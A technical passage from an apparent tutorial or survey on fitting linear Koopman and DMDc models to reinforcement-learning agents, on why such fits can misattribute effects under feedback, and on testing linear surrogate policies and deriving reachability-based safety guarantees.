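The largest eigenvalue therefore fell as agents improved on all three tasks, but Redman explains the fall differently for Acrobot. A good CartPole agent keeps the pole steady and a good lander descends slowly, so Redman interprets the fall on those tasks as a gain in stability. An Acrobot agent has to launch the arm upwards, so Redman attributes the fall to transient motion and describes the trajectories as *less* stable. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing the task as well as the change in the eigenvalue.

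The prediction on CartPole is good evidence that the metrics can contain information the reward curve lacks, because Redman made it before training the agents further. But it covers only one algorithm on one task. The study also compares the metrics only with median reward, which can stay flat while the best runs get longer. Simpler measures, such as the mean reward, the average tilt of the pole, or the randomness of the agent's choices, might have changed just as early.

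The on-off coding also affects the rank. Exactly one input is on at each step, so the inputs always add up to 1. If the model has no separate constant term, any effect that is present at every step regardless of the action, such as gravity on the lander, goes into every column of B. The direction of gravity then appears in the controllability matrix as one that the agent can influence. Only the differences between columns measure the effect of choosing one action over another.

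Redman lists several limits. All three environments have discrete actions, fixed deterministic rules, and fully observed states. The study covers two training algorithms and few checkpoints, and its only observables are the state and delayed copies of it. Redman leaves open whether the approach would work for abstract tasks such as chess. The largest eigenvalue may also be spurious, despite the fitted models' low reconstruction error (below 0.01).

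### Why an exact LTI model is rare

A better dictionary can sometimes make a Koopman model exact for a system without inputs, but almost never for one with inputs. In *Limitations of LTI Koopman Modeling for Nonlinear Control Systems*, Heeg and Worthmann (2026) consider systems of the form dx/dt = f(x) + Gu, where G is a constant matrix. They prove that when the dictionary contains the state and the input can affect every direction of the state space, an exact LTI model exists only if f is linear plus a constant, even with an infinite dictionary.

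With one state variable and dx/dt = f(x) + u, the proof is short. Since x is in the dictionary, the model must express its rate of change, so f must also be among the functions that the model can express. By the chain rule, the rate of change of f is

f′(x) f(x) + f′(x) u

In an LTI model, the factor multiplying u must be constant. So f′ is constant, which makes f a straight line.

The condition on the input is mild. It is enough for the linearisation to be controllable at a single state, and the input may act on some directions only indirectly, through the system's own dynamics. The theorem concerns the environment, not the policy, so it does not rule out an exact model for the running example, whose environment is linear, but it does rule one out for most physical tasks.

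Heeg and Worthmann illustrate the condition with two versions of a small system. In one, the input acts only on x₁:

dx₁/dt = x₁ − x₂² + u, dx₂/dt = x₂

The dictionary x₁, x₂, x₂² gives an exact LTI model, because x₂² changes at the rate 2x₂² and the input does not affect it. In the other version, the input acts on x₂ instead, so x₂² changes at the rate 2x₂² + 2x₂u. The effect of the input then depends on x₂, so a constant B cannot represent it.

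Heeg and Worthmann then fitted LTI models to the second version, using 10,000 random samples and polynomials of increasing degree. As the degree increased, the error in the part without input rose at first and then fell, but the error in the input part kept growing. An input changes x₂ᵖ at the rate p x₂ᵖ⁻¹u, which is 0 at x₂ = 0 and pu at x₂ = 1, so the effect is further from constant for higher powers. They took the largest error at each sample, so the growth need not be in x₁ or x₂ themselves. Still, enlarging the dictionary to improve the eigenvalues may worsen the estimate of the input's influence.

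Heeg and Worthmann show that allowing only observables on which the input has a constant effect moves the error from the input's effect to the prediction of the observables themselves. In their example, x₃ responds to the input, x₂ changes at the rate x₃, and x₁ changes at the rate x₂². The input has no direct effect on x₂², so this observable is allowed. But x₂² changes at the rate 2x₂x₃, and the input's effect on that product depends on x₂. A model that leaves the product out of its dictionary predicts x₂² badly, while one that includes it misstates the input's effect.

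An approximate model may still be good enough. In the Gymnasium version of CartPole, which Redman used, a run ends once the pole leans by more than 12 degrees. By the simulator's equations, a push turns the pole only about 2.5% less strongly at that angle than when upright, so a constant B is nearly right. In LunarLander, however, the main engine pushes along the craft's axis, so the same burn pushes the craft left when it leans left and right when it leans right. If both happen equally often in the records, the best constant estimate of the engine's effect on horizontal speed is about zero. Anyone reading B would conclude that the main engine does not move the craft sideways, even though a burn at the wrong tilt could carry it off the pad.

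### When the action depends on the state

DMDc can fail even if the environment is perfectly linear. *SLiDE* (Pütz, Glavas and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with a similar linear structure to forecast electricity prices and retail demand. The model requires inputs that affect the forecast quantity but are not affected by it. An agent's actions never meet this requirement, because the agent chooses them based on the state.

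Suppose the policy is linear in the dictionary, so u = Kz. Then for any matrix Δ of the same size as B,

(A + ΔK)z + (B − Δ)u = Az + Bu + Δ(Kz − u) = Az + Bu

The records determine only the closed-loop matrix, A + BK. The pair (A + ΔK, B − Δ) gives the same matrix, so it fits the records exactly as well as (A, B), and more data of this kind cannot distinguish the two.

Suppose the environment is x⁺ = 1.2x + u and the policy is u = −0.7x. The state grows by 20% per step without the agent and halves each step with it. Any model x⁺ = Ax + Bu with A − 0.7B = 0.5 perfectly fits data collected under this policy.

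| | A | B | Next state with the agent | Next state without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real environment | 1.2 | 1 | 0.5x | 1.2x |
| A model in which the action does nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5x | 0.5x |
| The DMDc fit | 0.34 | −0.23 | 0.5x | 0.34x |

The pseudoinverse selects the pair with the smallest entries, 0.34 and −0.23. This model predicts every recorded step perfectly, and its closed-loop multiplier of 0.5 is correct. But it makes an unstable environment look strongly stable, and it gets the sign of the action's effect wrong. An engineer who trusted it might reverse the feedback to u = +0.7x, expecting a multiplier of about 0.17, when the real multiplier would be 1.9.

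The result even depends on the units. If the actions are logged in units a tenth as large, the same data give A = 0.01 instead of 0.34. One easy test is therefore to rescale the actions and refit without any penalty. If A changes, the data do not determine it. Another test is to predict the actions from z by linear regression. If R² is close to 1, A and B are hard to estimate separately, because the uncertainty in an action's coefficient is proportional to 1/√(1 − R²). At an R² of 0.99, the uncertainty is ten times what it would be if the actions were unrelated to the state.

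Trained policies are usually nonlinear, which helps in estimating B. If an agent only pushes left or right depending on the sign of a normally distributed state, the action has a correlation of about 0.80 with that state, which leaves about 36% of the action's variance for estimating B. In the running example, the cubic term in the policy allows DMDc to recover 0.9 and 0.1.

However, this protection can disappear when the dictionary gets richer. Adding x³ to the dictionary in the running example makes the policy 2x − x³ a linear combination of the observables, so u = Kz again. The smallest solution for the next x is then

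x⁺ = 0.333x + 0.283x³ + 0.383u

The model predicts perfectly, but it overstates the effect of the action almost fourfold. Observables that capture the closed loop well may therefore be poorly suited to separating the agent from its environment.

Random exploration also helps. If the agent adds noise of standard deviation s to its actions, and random disturbances of standard deviation σ affect the next state, the typical error in B after m records is about σ/(s√m). In the example with u = −0.7x, if σ is 0.1 and s is 0.01, the typical error after 100 records is 1, which is as large as B itself, so even the sign of B is uncertain. After 10,000 records the typical error is 0.1. Exploration usually shrinks as an agent gets better at its task, so A and B may become harder to estimate during training, and a trend in either estimate could partly reflect the reduced exploration.

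This doesn't prove Redman's results wrong, because those agents choose between discrete actions, which makes their policies nonlinear, and policies trained with PPO or A2C usually choose with some randomness. But the CartPole results suggest that A reflects more than the environment's dynamics. For small tilts the simulator is almost linear, and without any push a tilt grows by a factor of about 1.08 per step, however well the agent has learned. If the fit fully separated these dynamics from the policy's effect, A's largest eigenvalue would be about 1.08 at every checkpoint, but Redman's eigenvalues change with training and differ between PPO and A2C.

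A may include part of the agent's feedback, or the fit may have discarded weak patterns in the data that reflect the instability. If A includes feedback, its eigenvalue could still be a useful measure of progress, because it would partly track the closed loop. In the linear example, strengthening the policy from −0.7x to −x lowers the closed-loop multiplier from 0.5 to 0.2 and the fitted A from 0.34 to 0.10. But such an A would not reliably predict what would happen if the agent were switched off.

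### Knowing or testing the effect of the action

The problem disappears if the builder already knows B. Proctor and colleagues treat this case separately, by subtracting Bu from each next state and then fitting A alone. The pyKoopman software tutorial *Dynamic mode decomposition with control on a 2D linear system* reproduces an example from their paper in which x₁⁺ = 1.5x₁ + u and x₂⁺ = 0.1x₂. If a controller u = −x₁ keeps this system stable, fitting both matrices gives 0.25 for the entry of A that should be 1.5, while fitting A with B known gives the correct value.

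With a simulator, the builder can measure each action's effect directly by resetting the environment to the same state before trying each one. Without a simulator, the builder can add known random changes to the agent's actions. These changes have to be large enough to show up above other disturbances, but small enough to keep the system within the states the model should cover. On a real machine they can also be dangerous, especially close to the boundary of an unsafe basin.

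Dahdah and Forbes (2024), in *Closed-loop Koopman operator approximation*, faced this trade-off with an inverted pendulum on a motor-driven arm. The pendulum falls without a controller, so they could only record it with one running. They added random signals to the controller's targets and to the motor voltage, as strong as possible without making the pendulum fall. Their method fits models of the closed loop and the uncontrolled system together, using the controller's known equations as a constraint so that the two models always agree.

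They compared this with ordinary EDMD, which treats the recorded voltage as an external input. The pendulum data contained little noise, and without a penalty on large coefficients both methods found the same model. With a large penalty, both wrongly modeled the uncontrolled pendulum as stable. A common way of choosing the penalty, by how well the model predicts uncontrolled motion, led to this error because it selected the largest candidate, 1,000. An accurate model of the uncontrolled pendulum is unstable, so its long forecasts diverge, and only a falsely stable model gets a finite score.

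With the controller attached, the models scored best at the smallest penalty, 0.001. These models were unstable without the controller and stable with it, as they should be. Both methods had an R² of about 0.90 on 20 test runs, compared with 0.32 for the new method when its penalty was 1,000. How the models were scored therefore mattered more in this experiment than the choice of method. The two methods also performed similarly in a simulated test with more noise, with typical errors of 3.3% for EDMD and 3.2% for the new method.

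The method assumes a known linear controller, so it does not apply directly to a neural network, and Dahdah and Forbes leave nonlinear controllers to future work. But the builder of an agent can run its network on any state, which makes it possible to connect the network to the fitted model of the environment and score the two together.

### Bilinear models

Better data cannot make an LTI model exact when the effect of an action depends on the state. A bilinear model adds products of actions and observables:

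z⁺ = Az + B₀u + u₁B₁z + u₂B₂z + …

The effect of input u₁ can now vary with z. For the lander, a product of main-engine thrust and tilt would represent the sideways push that a constant B averages out. Strässer and colleagues cite a result that an accurate Koopman model of a nonlinear system with inputs generally must be at least bilinear, even when the input enters the original equations linearly. They also describe successful uses of LTI models, such as controlling soft robots and drones, but warn that these models can fail and offer no guarantee for the real system.

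For agents with discrete actions represented as on-off inputs, exactly one product term in a bilinear model is active at each step, so the model amounts to a separate matrix for each action. LunarLander would have four matrices, one for doing nothing and one for each engine. Someone with a simulator can fit each matrix separately by taking its action from many starting states. The SafEDMD method collects data in a similar way, one input value at a time, to obtain a bilinear model with an error bound for use in robust guarantees.

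Fitting a bilinear model to an agent's ordinary runs does not solve the feedback problem, though. If u = Kz, a change in B₀ can still offset a change in A, as before. The products can add further ambiguity. For example, if u = −0.7x, then ux = −0.7x², so the fit cannot separate the effect of ux from that of an x² term already in the dictionary.

A bilinear model is also harder to explain. Each action's effect changes with the state, so a user can't read the effects from a single list, and the rank of [B, AB, …] no longer determines which states the agent can reach. A user can still compute an action's effect in a particular state or across a range of tilts. For the lander, the effects across that range would be more informative than a single coefficient.

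### Comparing agents by their fitted models

Redman suggests InputDSA as a more principled way to compare agents. *InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) fits a linear model with inputs to each of two systems, rotates one controllability matrix to match the other as closely as possible, and compares the two. It then scores the difference between the two A matrices and between the two B matrices separately. This comparison uses the size of the effects, which the rank does not measure.

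In their main application to agents, they fit the model to the network itself. The state z is the network's internal activity and the inputs are its observations, so the A matrix describes how activity persists inside the network and does not show whether the agent's behaviour is stable. They trained 15 agents to find the source of a simulated odour plume and compared the five best, which succeeded in 20% to 65% of trials, with five that never succeeded. The successful networks were more alike in how they responded to their inputs than the failed ones. Internal dynamics did not differ significantly between the two groups.

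Huang and colleagues also found that when the records cover only part of the state, DMDc attributes an input's delayed effects to the wrong matrix. These effects reach the recorded part of the state through the unrecorded part. They tested this on simulated 20-dimensional systems with two recorded variables, checking whether the comparison grouped together systems with the same B. DMDc scored 0.19, where 1 means perfect separation. Their own variant, which first estimates the hidden state from past data, scored 0.83. They acknowledge that state and input can be difficult or impossible to separate when the input is a linear function of the state.

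The variant does not always work. Mai and Clarke (2026), in *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, applied it to agents built on recurrent networks whose internal connections stay fixed during training. Some distances exceeded a million, so they returned to plain DMDc. They trained 100 such agents on simulated locomotion tasks and again found that the ten best were more alike than the ten worst. Each network was trained only once, so chance may explain part of the differences in performance.

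Their inputs included the agent's current observation, previous action and previous reward, all of which depend on what the network did earlier. Successful agents also tend to see similar observations, so their fitted matrices may be alike partly because their data are. Giving every network the same recorded inputs would deal with both problems, since the inputs would not depend on any network's own actions.

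## Testing the surrogate against the policy in action

A surrogate that copies the policy can also control the agent in the policy's place, so people can compare how the two behave in the environment as well as their outputs on recorded states. Here are five useful tests, from weakest to strongest.

1. Agreement on the policy's own states: in states from the agent's runs, both choose the same or nearly the same action.
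2. Agreement on the surrogate's own states: the surrogate controls the agent, and the tester queries the policy in every state it reaches.
3. Equal return: both earn about the same total reward.
4. Equal failures: from the same starts, the surrogate fails where the policy fails.
5. Equal response to interventions: when the tester changes a state variable, both change their actions in the same way.

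The order is only a guide, since a surrogate can pass a later test and fail an earlier one.

In the running example, the best linear copy of the policy is u = 0.65x. If a tester compares only the direction of the push, for starts between −1.4 and 1.4, the surrogate agrees with the policy in every state of both the policy's runs and its own, so it scores 100% on the first two tests. But the surrogate's runs settle at 0, while the agent's end at +1 or −1.

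Two policies with equal return can fail in different situations. If two landers each crash in 50 of the same 1,000 starts and their crashes are unrelated, both will crash in only two or three of them. The tester should therefore run the agent and the surrogate from the same starts, with the same random disturbances, and report the share of the agent's failures that the surrogate reproduces.

Interventions show what happens outside ordinary runs. Once the agent in the running example has settled at +1, the surrogate u = x matches the policy's action of 1 exactly. If a disturbance moves the state to 1.1, the policy lowers its push to 0.869 and the state returns to 1. With the surrogate in control, the push rises to 1.1, which cancels the environment's pull, so the state stays at 1.1.

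### How disagreements add up

If a surrogate agrees with the policy in 99% of states and its disagreements are independent, the chance of no disagreement in 200 steps is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. In practice, disagreements may cluster. If they all fell in one run out of 100, the surrogate would copy 99 runs perfectly and differ at every step of the other, which could be the dangerous one.

One wrong action can lead to a state that is missing from the surrogate's training data, where further mistakes are more likely. In the worst case, the surrogate loses one unit of reward at every step from its first mistake onwards. If the chance of a first mistake is ε per step, the expected loss over T steps is approximately

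εT²/2

as long as εT is small. With ε = 0.001, the exact loss is 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length of the run almost quadruples the loss.

The bound is better if the tester measures ε on the states the surrogate itself reaches. If one wrong action adds at most c to the total loss when the original policy takes over afterwards, the expected loss is at most cεT, so doubling the episode length T only doubles the bound. However, c can be as large as T on tasks where a mistake cannot be corrected.

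### Training on the surrogate's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in 2011 to deal with this mismatch between the training states and the states that a copied policy reaches. The method repeats four steps:

1. Fit a surrogate to states from the original policy's runs, labelled with the policy's actions.
2. Let the surrogate control the agent, and record the states it reaches.
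3. Query the original policy for its action in each of these states.
4. Add the new pairs to the data and fit the surrogate again.

VIPER (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses this procedure to train decision trees. It gives more weight to states in which the agent estimates that a wrong action would lose more reward. A rare state in which a car must brake for a pedestrian could therefore count for more than many uneventful ones.

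Neither method can make a linear surrogate behave in a way that no linear policy can. In the running example, no linear policy makes some runs settle at +1 and others at −1, so DAgger cannot train a linear surrogate that does, however much data it collects.

The extra data can also make the explanation worse. A linear model has few coefficients, so fitting it to states that only the surrogate visits may reduce its accuracy on states that the agent visits. Anyone who uses DAgger to build an explanation should report the surrogate's agreement with the agent on both sets of states.

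### Surrogate policies for trained agents

Li and colleagues used a method called SILVER to derive linear rules for agents with two actions. They computed Shapley values, which split the difference between the policy's output in a state and its average output into a contribution from each state variable. They then grouped the states into two clusters by these values, found states about equally far from both cluster centres, and fitted a linear boundary to those states. They derived one rule each for DQN, PPO and A2C agents on CartPole, and all three rules reached the maximum reward of 500 in a test of 10 episodes.

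In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The rule for the DQN agent pushes left when the velocity is below 0.0033 + 0.013x, where x is the position. This threshold is always close to zero, so the car pushes roughly in the direction it is already moving. The rule performed slightly worse than the original agent, while the PPO and A2C rules outperformed their agents. But in the environment's standard units, the printed PPO and A2C rules would push right in every state, so the car could not climb out. Li and colleagues may have rescaled the inputs, so it is worth running a published formula before trusting its coefficients.

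With more than two actions, a state can lie near several clusters, so the clusters no longer show which action it belongs to. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, instead query the policy for its action in each boundary state. They tested this on the Atari games MsPacman and RoadRunner, using a neural network to reduce the screen to 16 numbers. They used one boundary point for each pair of actions, or 36 points for the nine actions in MsPacman and 153 for the 18 in RoadRunner. This is very little data, since a logistic regression for MsPacman, with nine actions and 16 inputs, has up to 153 coefficients.

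Their results show how far agreement and performance can diverge. Logistic regression agreed with the PPO agent in 82.9% of MsPacman states but performed poorly, while a decision tree that agreed with the DQN agent in only 54.7% of RoadRunner states slightly outperformed that agent.

They also ran a study with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. Each participant saw four MsPacman states and a decision tree, worked out which action the tree would choose, and then rated their trust in it. This measures whether people can follow the tree, but not whether the tree is faithful to the agent. It also gives no evidence about linear surrogates, because participants saw only the tree.

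For ReShap, Qian and colleagues repeated the design with 50 people. Their four questions list values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the new tree tests feature 13 first. The earlier paper's tree uses those three features, so the participants may have judged that tree instead.

ReShap also drops the boundary points and fits each surrogate to every state from 1,000 of the agent's runs. The table gives the surrogates' returns as percentages of the original agent's return.

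| Agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1471.0 |

Logistic regression is a fairer test of linearity than linear regression, which treats action codes as quantities. It beats the tree for three of the seven agents. The table leaves out the A2C agents for the two Atari games because each chose a single action throughout, which any surrogate can copy perfectly.

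The Atari results are weaker evidence for linearity than they seem, because a neural network has already turned the image into the surrogate's 16 inputs. These inputs also have no plain meaning, so their coefficients explain little. LunarLander's inputs are physical quantities, which makes its formulas much easier to read.

### What trees and rules add

A single linear model applies the same coefficients everywhere, whereas a tree can use different rules in different regions. But an ordinary tree splits on one variable at a time, so it needs many splits to approximate a boundary that depends on, say, height and speed together. Logistic regression can represent such a boundary with one set of coefficients, which may help explain its advantage on two of the three LunarLander agents.

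The comparison also favours trees if readers ignore the size of the surrogates. Qian and colleagues show their trees only to a depth of three, but the returns in the table come from the full trees. For LunarLander, the logistic regression has only 36 coefficients, nine for each of the four actions. A fair comparison would use surrogates of similar size and measure the return of the tree shown to readers.

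ORCAID combines both approaches for agents with continuous actions. It divides the state space with conditions on weighted sums of variables, fits a linear model in each region, and merges neighbouring regions where one model is accurate enough. On MountainCar, the result has two rules and the same performance as the original agent:

- if the condition holds, the action is 0.8x + 0.4;
- otherwise, the action is 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9.

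Here x and v are position and velocity, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The output of the first formula is always a push to the right, and the output of the second is always a push to the left. The condition that selects the formula is therefore the most important part of the explanation, and the coefficients on x and v only adjust the strength of the push.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine control tasks with up to 17 state variables and six actions. They trained three agents per task and three surrogates per agent, and ran each surrogate for 1,000 episodes. They compared ORCAID with ordinary decision trees and two other rule-based methods, Cubist and RuleFit, and used DAgger with all of them. ORCAID matched or exceeded the others' return on most tasks. Cubist did slightly better on HalfCheetah, a running task, but the difference was not significant, and Cubist's models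 were consistently larger.

Lower action error did not always lead to a higher return, even with DAgger. On the inverted double pendulum, small deviations could upset the balance. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues judged interpretability by model size and by the ratings of six language models, so they have no direct evidence that people understand the rules better.

Such a surrogate can become large, even for a single task like docking a ship. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022) copies a PPO agent that docks a simulated ship in a model of Trondheim harbour. A linear model tree splits on one variable at a time and has a linear formula in each final region, or leaf. The agent observes nine variables and sets the force and angle of two thrusters and the force of a third.

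Over 1,000 episodes, the tree's average error was between 7.6% and 9.3% of each control's range. Gjærum and colleagues stopped each episode at step 800 because by then the ship had usually arrived and was repeating the same states. The tree was accurate near the berth, so including these states would have lowered its average error. The largest errors usually came early in the episode, far from the harbour. The researchers also collected extra training data from episodes in which the tree had failed to dock, which resembles DAgger but concentrates on failures.

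The tree had 681 leaves, each with ten coefficients for each of five outputs. That makes 34,050 coefficients, about a fifth as many as the network has weights. People can follow the decision in one state but cannot take in the whole tree. A follow-up paper, *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022), fixed the order in which the tree splits on the variables. This made the tree more accurate and faster to build, and removed the need for the repeated data collection.

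The tree explains an action by multiplying each coefficient by the variable's current value and comparing the sizes of the products. This can mislead near the goal. When the ship is at the berth, its distance is zero, so the explanation gives distance no importance, even though distance could become the main reason for the next action if a wave moved the ship. The coefficient itself is a better guide to how a disturbance would affect the action.

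### Linear policies trained directly

The best evidence that simple control can be enough comes from policies that were linear from the start. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), Rajeswaran and colleagues trained linear policies on simulated locomotion tasks and found them competitive with neural networks. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), Mania, Guy and Recht repeatedly tried small random changes to a linear policy's coefficients and adjusted the coefficients in the directions that earned more reward. Their method needed about as much data as the best methods of the time on the same kind of task, but its results varied widely between random seeds.

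These results show that good linear policies exist for some tasks that seem to need a network, but not that a particular network behaves linearly, because very different policies can solve the same task. In the running example, u = 2 − x always reaches the goal, but anyone who used it to explain the cubic policy would miss the unsafe outcome.

Two linear policies can solve the same task in different ways. Li and colleagues' CartPole rule for a PPO agent gives equal weight to the pole's tilt and the tilt's rate of change, while the ReShap rule for a PPO agent gives tilt 6.5 times as much weight as its rate of change. Qian and colleagues report comparable performance for the two methods over 100 episodes. The rules may describe different networks, so both could be faithful, but a high return does not show how strongly a given agent responds to tilt.

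High return may also depend on easy test conditions. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that the usual benchmarks, which start every run in nearly the same way, produce policies that work only along a narrow path. Policies trained from more varied starting states could recover from large pushes. A linear surrogate and a network could therefore earn the same return in the standard test but respond differently to a push.

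A directly trained linear policy is still a useful baseline. If it performs as well as the network, including in the failure and intervention tests, the builder can deploy it instead. Its coefficients are then the policy itself, so there is no gap between the surrogate and the original. A stability claim would still need a model of the environment.

### Matching outputs without matching responses

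Fidelity to a network and success at the network's task can change independently. Eshbaugh calls the R² between a network and its best linear surrogate the linearity score. On data from the function x sin x, a network had an R² of 0.98 against the data but a linearity score of about zero, which was correct because no straight line could copy that function.

The score was less informative about accuracy on house prices, where it was nearly the same for the middle of the income range and the top tenth. In the middle range, the surrogate's typical prediction error was 0.199 higher than the network's, but in the top tenth it was 0.086 lower because the network was less accurate there. A surrogate that earns a higher return than its agent may likewise be leaving out the agent's mistakes, which a safety reviewer often needs to find.

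Two models can also agree on an answer for different reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each pair of models, they computed the squared correlation between the models' confidence in "yes", and then between the changes in that confidence when they removed one sentence at a time. The median was 0.718 for confidence and 0.451 for the changes. When they removed single words instead, the median for the changes fell to 0.168.

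Part of the gap arises because the models agree on which questions have the answer "yes". Among those questions, the two medians were 0.498 and 0.428, and among questions with the answer "no" they were 0.407 and 0.429. The surrogates in this study were other language models, so the numbers do not carry over to linear models of agents. Those models could have the same problem, though. A lander's surrogate might have high overall agreement because it distinguishes flying from standing on the pad, but still predict poorly which engine fires in the air. Testers can check this by reporting agreement separately for each action and each phase of the task.

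An average can also hide large differences between inputs. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence influenced GPT-4o most. Qwen's prediction was right for 82% of questions in which one sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer, but for only 47% of the rest. Similarly, the simplified language models that Friedman and colleagues tested on brackets closely matched the original models on familiar patterns but not on unfamiliar ones.

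The clearest evidence that responses need a separate test comes from flow control. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (Kong and Fresca, 2026) used surrogates of the environment to design controllers for simulated fluids. In one task, three cylinders rotate to reduce a combined measure of drag and lift. A surrogate that used only the cylinders' rotation and the forces on them predicted this measure with a correlation of 0.9996. The measure is a simple function of those forces, so a high score was easy to achieve. But the forces do not fully describe the wake behind the cylinders, which determines how the flow responds to a rotation.

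To test the response, Kong and Fresca measured slopes in the full simulation by slightly raising and then slightly lowering one action from the same state. They compared these with the surrogate's slopes at 24 held-out states for each of the three cylinders and found a correlation of only 0.459. A controller built from the surrogate's slopes made the objective 18.04% worse than no control. The same kind of controller built from another surrogate, whose slopes had a correlation of 0.938 with the measured ones, improved the objective by 16.04%.

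In one approach, a surrogate is accepted only if its slopes pass three tests, with thresholds fixed in advance. The overall correlation must be at least 0.70, the signs must agree in at least 70% of cases, and the median correlation for individual controls must be at least 0.50. These thresholds are empirical and do not guarantee that a controller will work. Conversely, in a turbulence task, a surrogate failed all three tests although its slopes pointed in a useful direction at every tested state. It had captured the average response but not how the response changed from state to state.

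The same audit works for a linear surrogate of a policy, and it takes less work because it only requires querying the policy. The tester compares the slopes of the policy and the surrogate for each state variable, using logits if the actions are discrete. In the running example at x = 1, the policy's slope is −1 and the slope of the surrogate u = 0.65x is +0.65, so the audit shows that the surrogate's slope has the wrong sign.

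Passing the audit is evidence that a surrogate is faithful only near the tested states and actions. On a task with one rotating cylinder, the slopes of Kong and Fresca's surrogate had a correlation of 0.996 with the measured ones. But when they optimised a controller through the surrogate without keeping it close to a simple, tested control law, the controller performed 0.52% worse than no control. Optimisation had moved the controller to a part of the cycle where its actions no longer matched the measured slopes. In another task, a surrogate passed at one fixed action but failed around the actions that the finished controller used. Testers therefore have to repeat the audit in the states that the agent reaches, and again whenever retraining changes those states.

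## Making a safety claim that includes the surrogate's error

A surrogate that fails these tests can still support a safety claim, provided the claim allows for its error. The builder keeps the linear model, adds its error as a disturbance of limited size, and claims only what holds for every disturbance within the limit. If S is the surrogate and w is the disturbance, the model becomes

x⁺ = S(x) + w, with |w| ≤ ε

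The real agent is one of the systems that fit this description, so anything true of all of them is true of the agent. A crude surrogate can therefore still be sound, meaning that it leads to no false claims, but it has a larger ε and supports fewer claims.

The DMD fit to the running example, x⁺ = 0.965x, wrongly predicts that the agent approaches 0 from every start. If we allow for an error of up to 0.135 at each step, the largest the fit makes, an agent that starts at 0.5 could be anywhere from −0.70 to 1.42 after nine steps. This range includes the agent's actual position, 0.82, but is too wide to determine the outcome. At the tenth step the range extends past 1.5, where the error bound no longer applies.

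### The running example around the goal

A surrogate fitted near the goal does much better. Let e = x − 1, so that e = 0 at the goal. The closed loop becomes

de/dt = (1 + e) − (1 + e)³ = −2e − 3e² − e³

The first term is the linearisation at the goal. The other two are its Taylor remainder, which now becomes the disturbance w. Ignoring its direction,

|w| ≤ 3|e|² + |e|³ = (3|e| + |e|²)|e|

The linear term pulls the state towards the goal at a rate of 2|e|. The distance therefore shrinks whenever 3|e| + |e|² < 2, which means

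|e| < (√17 − 3)/2 ≈ 0.56

Every start between 0.44 and 1.56 returns to the goal.

The true basin reaches down to e = −1 and has no upper limit, so the cautious bound leaves out much of it. Above the goal, both remainder terms push the state back towards it, but the bound treats them as pushing away. Below the goal, the squared term pushes the state away and the cubic term pushes it back. Omitting the cubic term on that side, where it only helps, extends the limit from 0.56 to 0.67. Using its exact value extends the limit to 1, the true edge of the basin.

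A less accurate surrogate shrinks the region further. If the builder had estimated the slope at the goal as −1.5 instead of −2, the disturbance would have to include the missing −0.5e. The condition would become 3|e| + |e|² < 1, which certifies |e| < 0.30, a weaker claim that is still true.

The same algebra gives a margin against outside pushes. A state that starts within 0.3 of the goal stays there as long as the push is smaller than

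2(0.3) − 3(0.3)² − (0.3)³ ≈ 0.30

In the real loop, a steady downward push has to exceed 0.385 to move the agent from the goal to the unsafe outcome.

### Reachable sets from linearised models

For starts further away, the builder can linearise again at every step and carry a whole set of states forward. This set must contain every state the agent could be in. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss described such a method, conservative linearisation, in 2008. Each step has three parts:

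1. Linearise the loop at the centre of the current set.
2. Bound the remainder over the whole set.
3. Move the set with the linear model, then enlarge it by the bound.

Suppose the running example moves in Euler steps of 0.1 and starts anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. At the centre, 0.5, the next state is 0.5375 and the slope is 1.025, so the linear model moves the set to 0.5375 ± 0.1025. The second derivative is at most 0.36 in magnitude on the starting set, so the linear model's error is at most ½ × 0.36 × 0.1² = 0.0018. Adding this error to both ends gives a set from 0.4332 to 0.6418, while the exact set runs from 0.4336 to 0.6384. After ten such steps, the computed set runs from 0.761 to 0.936 and the exact set from 0.765 to 0.905.

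The computed set lies within 0.56 of the goal after two steps. The distance shrinks under the same condition in this stepped version, so every start between 0.4 and 0.6 reaches the goal. This extends the certified region slightly below 0.44. A starting set that includes 0 would grow until it covered both outcomes, which is correct.

In continuous time, the error bound has to cover every state reached during the step, but computing those states requires the error bound. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) follows a 2013 strategy of Althoff's, which is to guess the set of reached states, bound the error over that guess, and compute the set again with that bound. The result is valid if it lies inside the guess. Otherwise, the builder has to enlarge the guess and repeat the calculation.

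*Mesh-Based Affine Abstraction of Nonlinear Systems with Tighter Bounds* (2018) cites hybridisation, which divides the state space into cells and uses a separate linear model, with its own error bound, in each. The linear models have smaller errors in smaller cells, but halving the cell width along all six of LunarLander's continuous variables multiplies the number of cells by 64.

These methods require equations for the environment and a bound on the curvature of the closed loop. Someone with the simulator's code and a smooth network can check both. For a physical robot, the equations only approximate the dynamics, so w has to include their error as well.

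### Linear bounds on the network

ReLU policies have kinks, so the Taylor bound does not apply to them directly. Linear bound propagation instead bounds the network above and below with linear functions. It bounds each neuron this way, then combines the bounds layer by layer.

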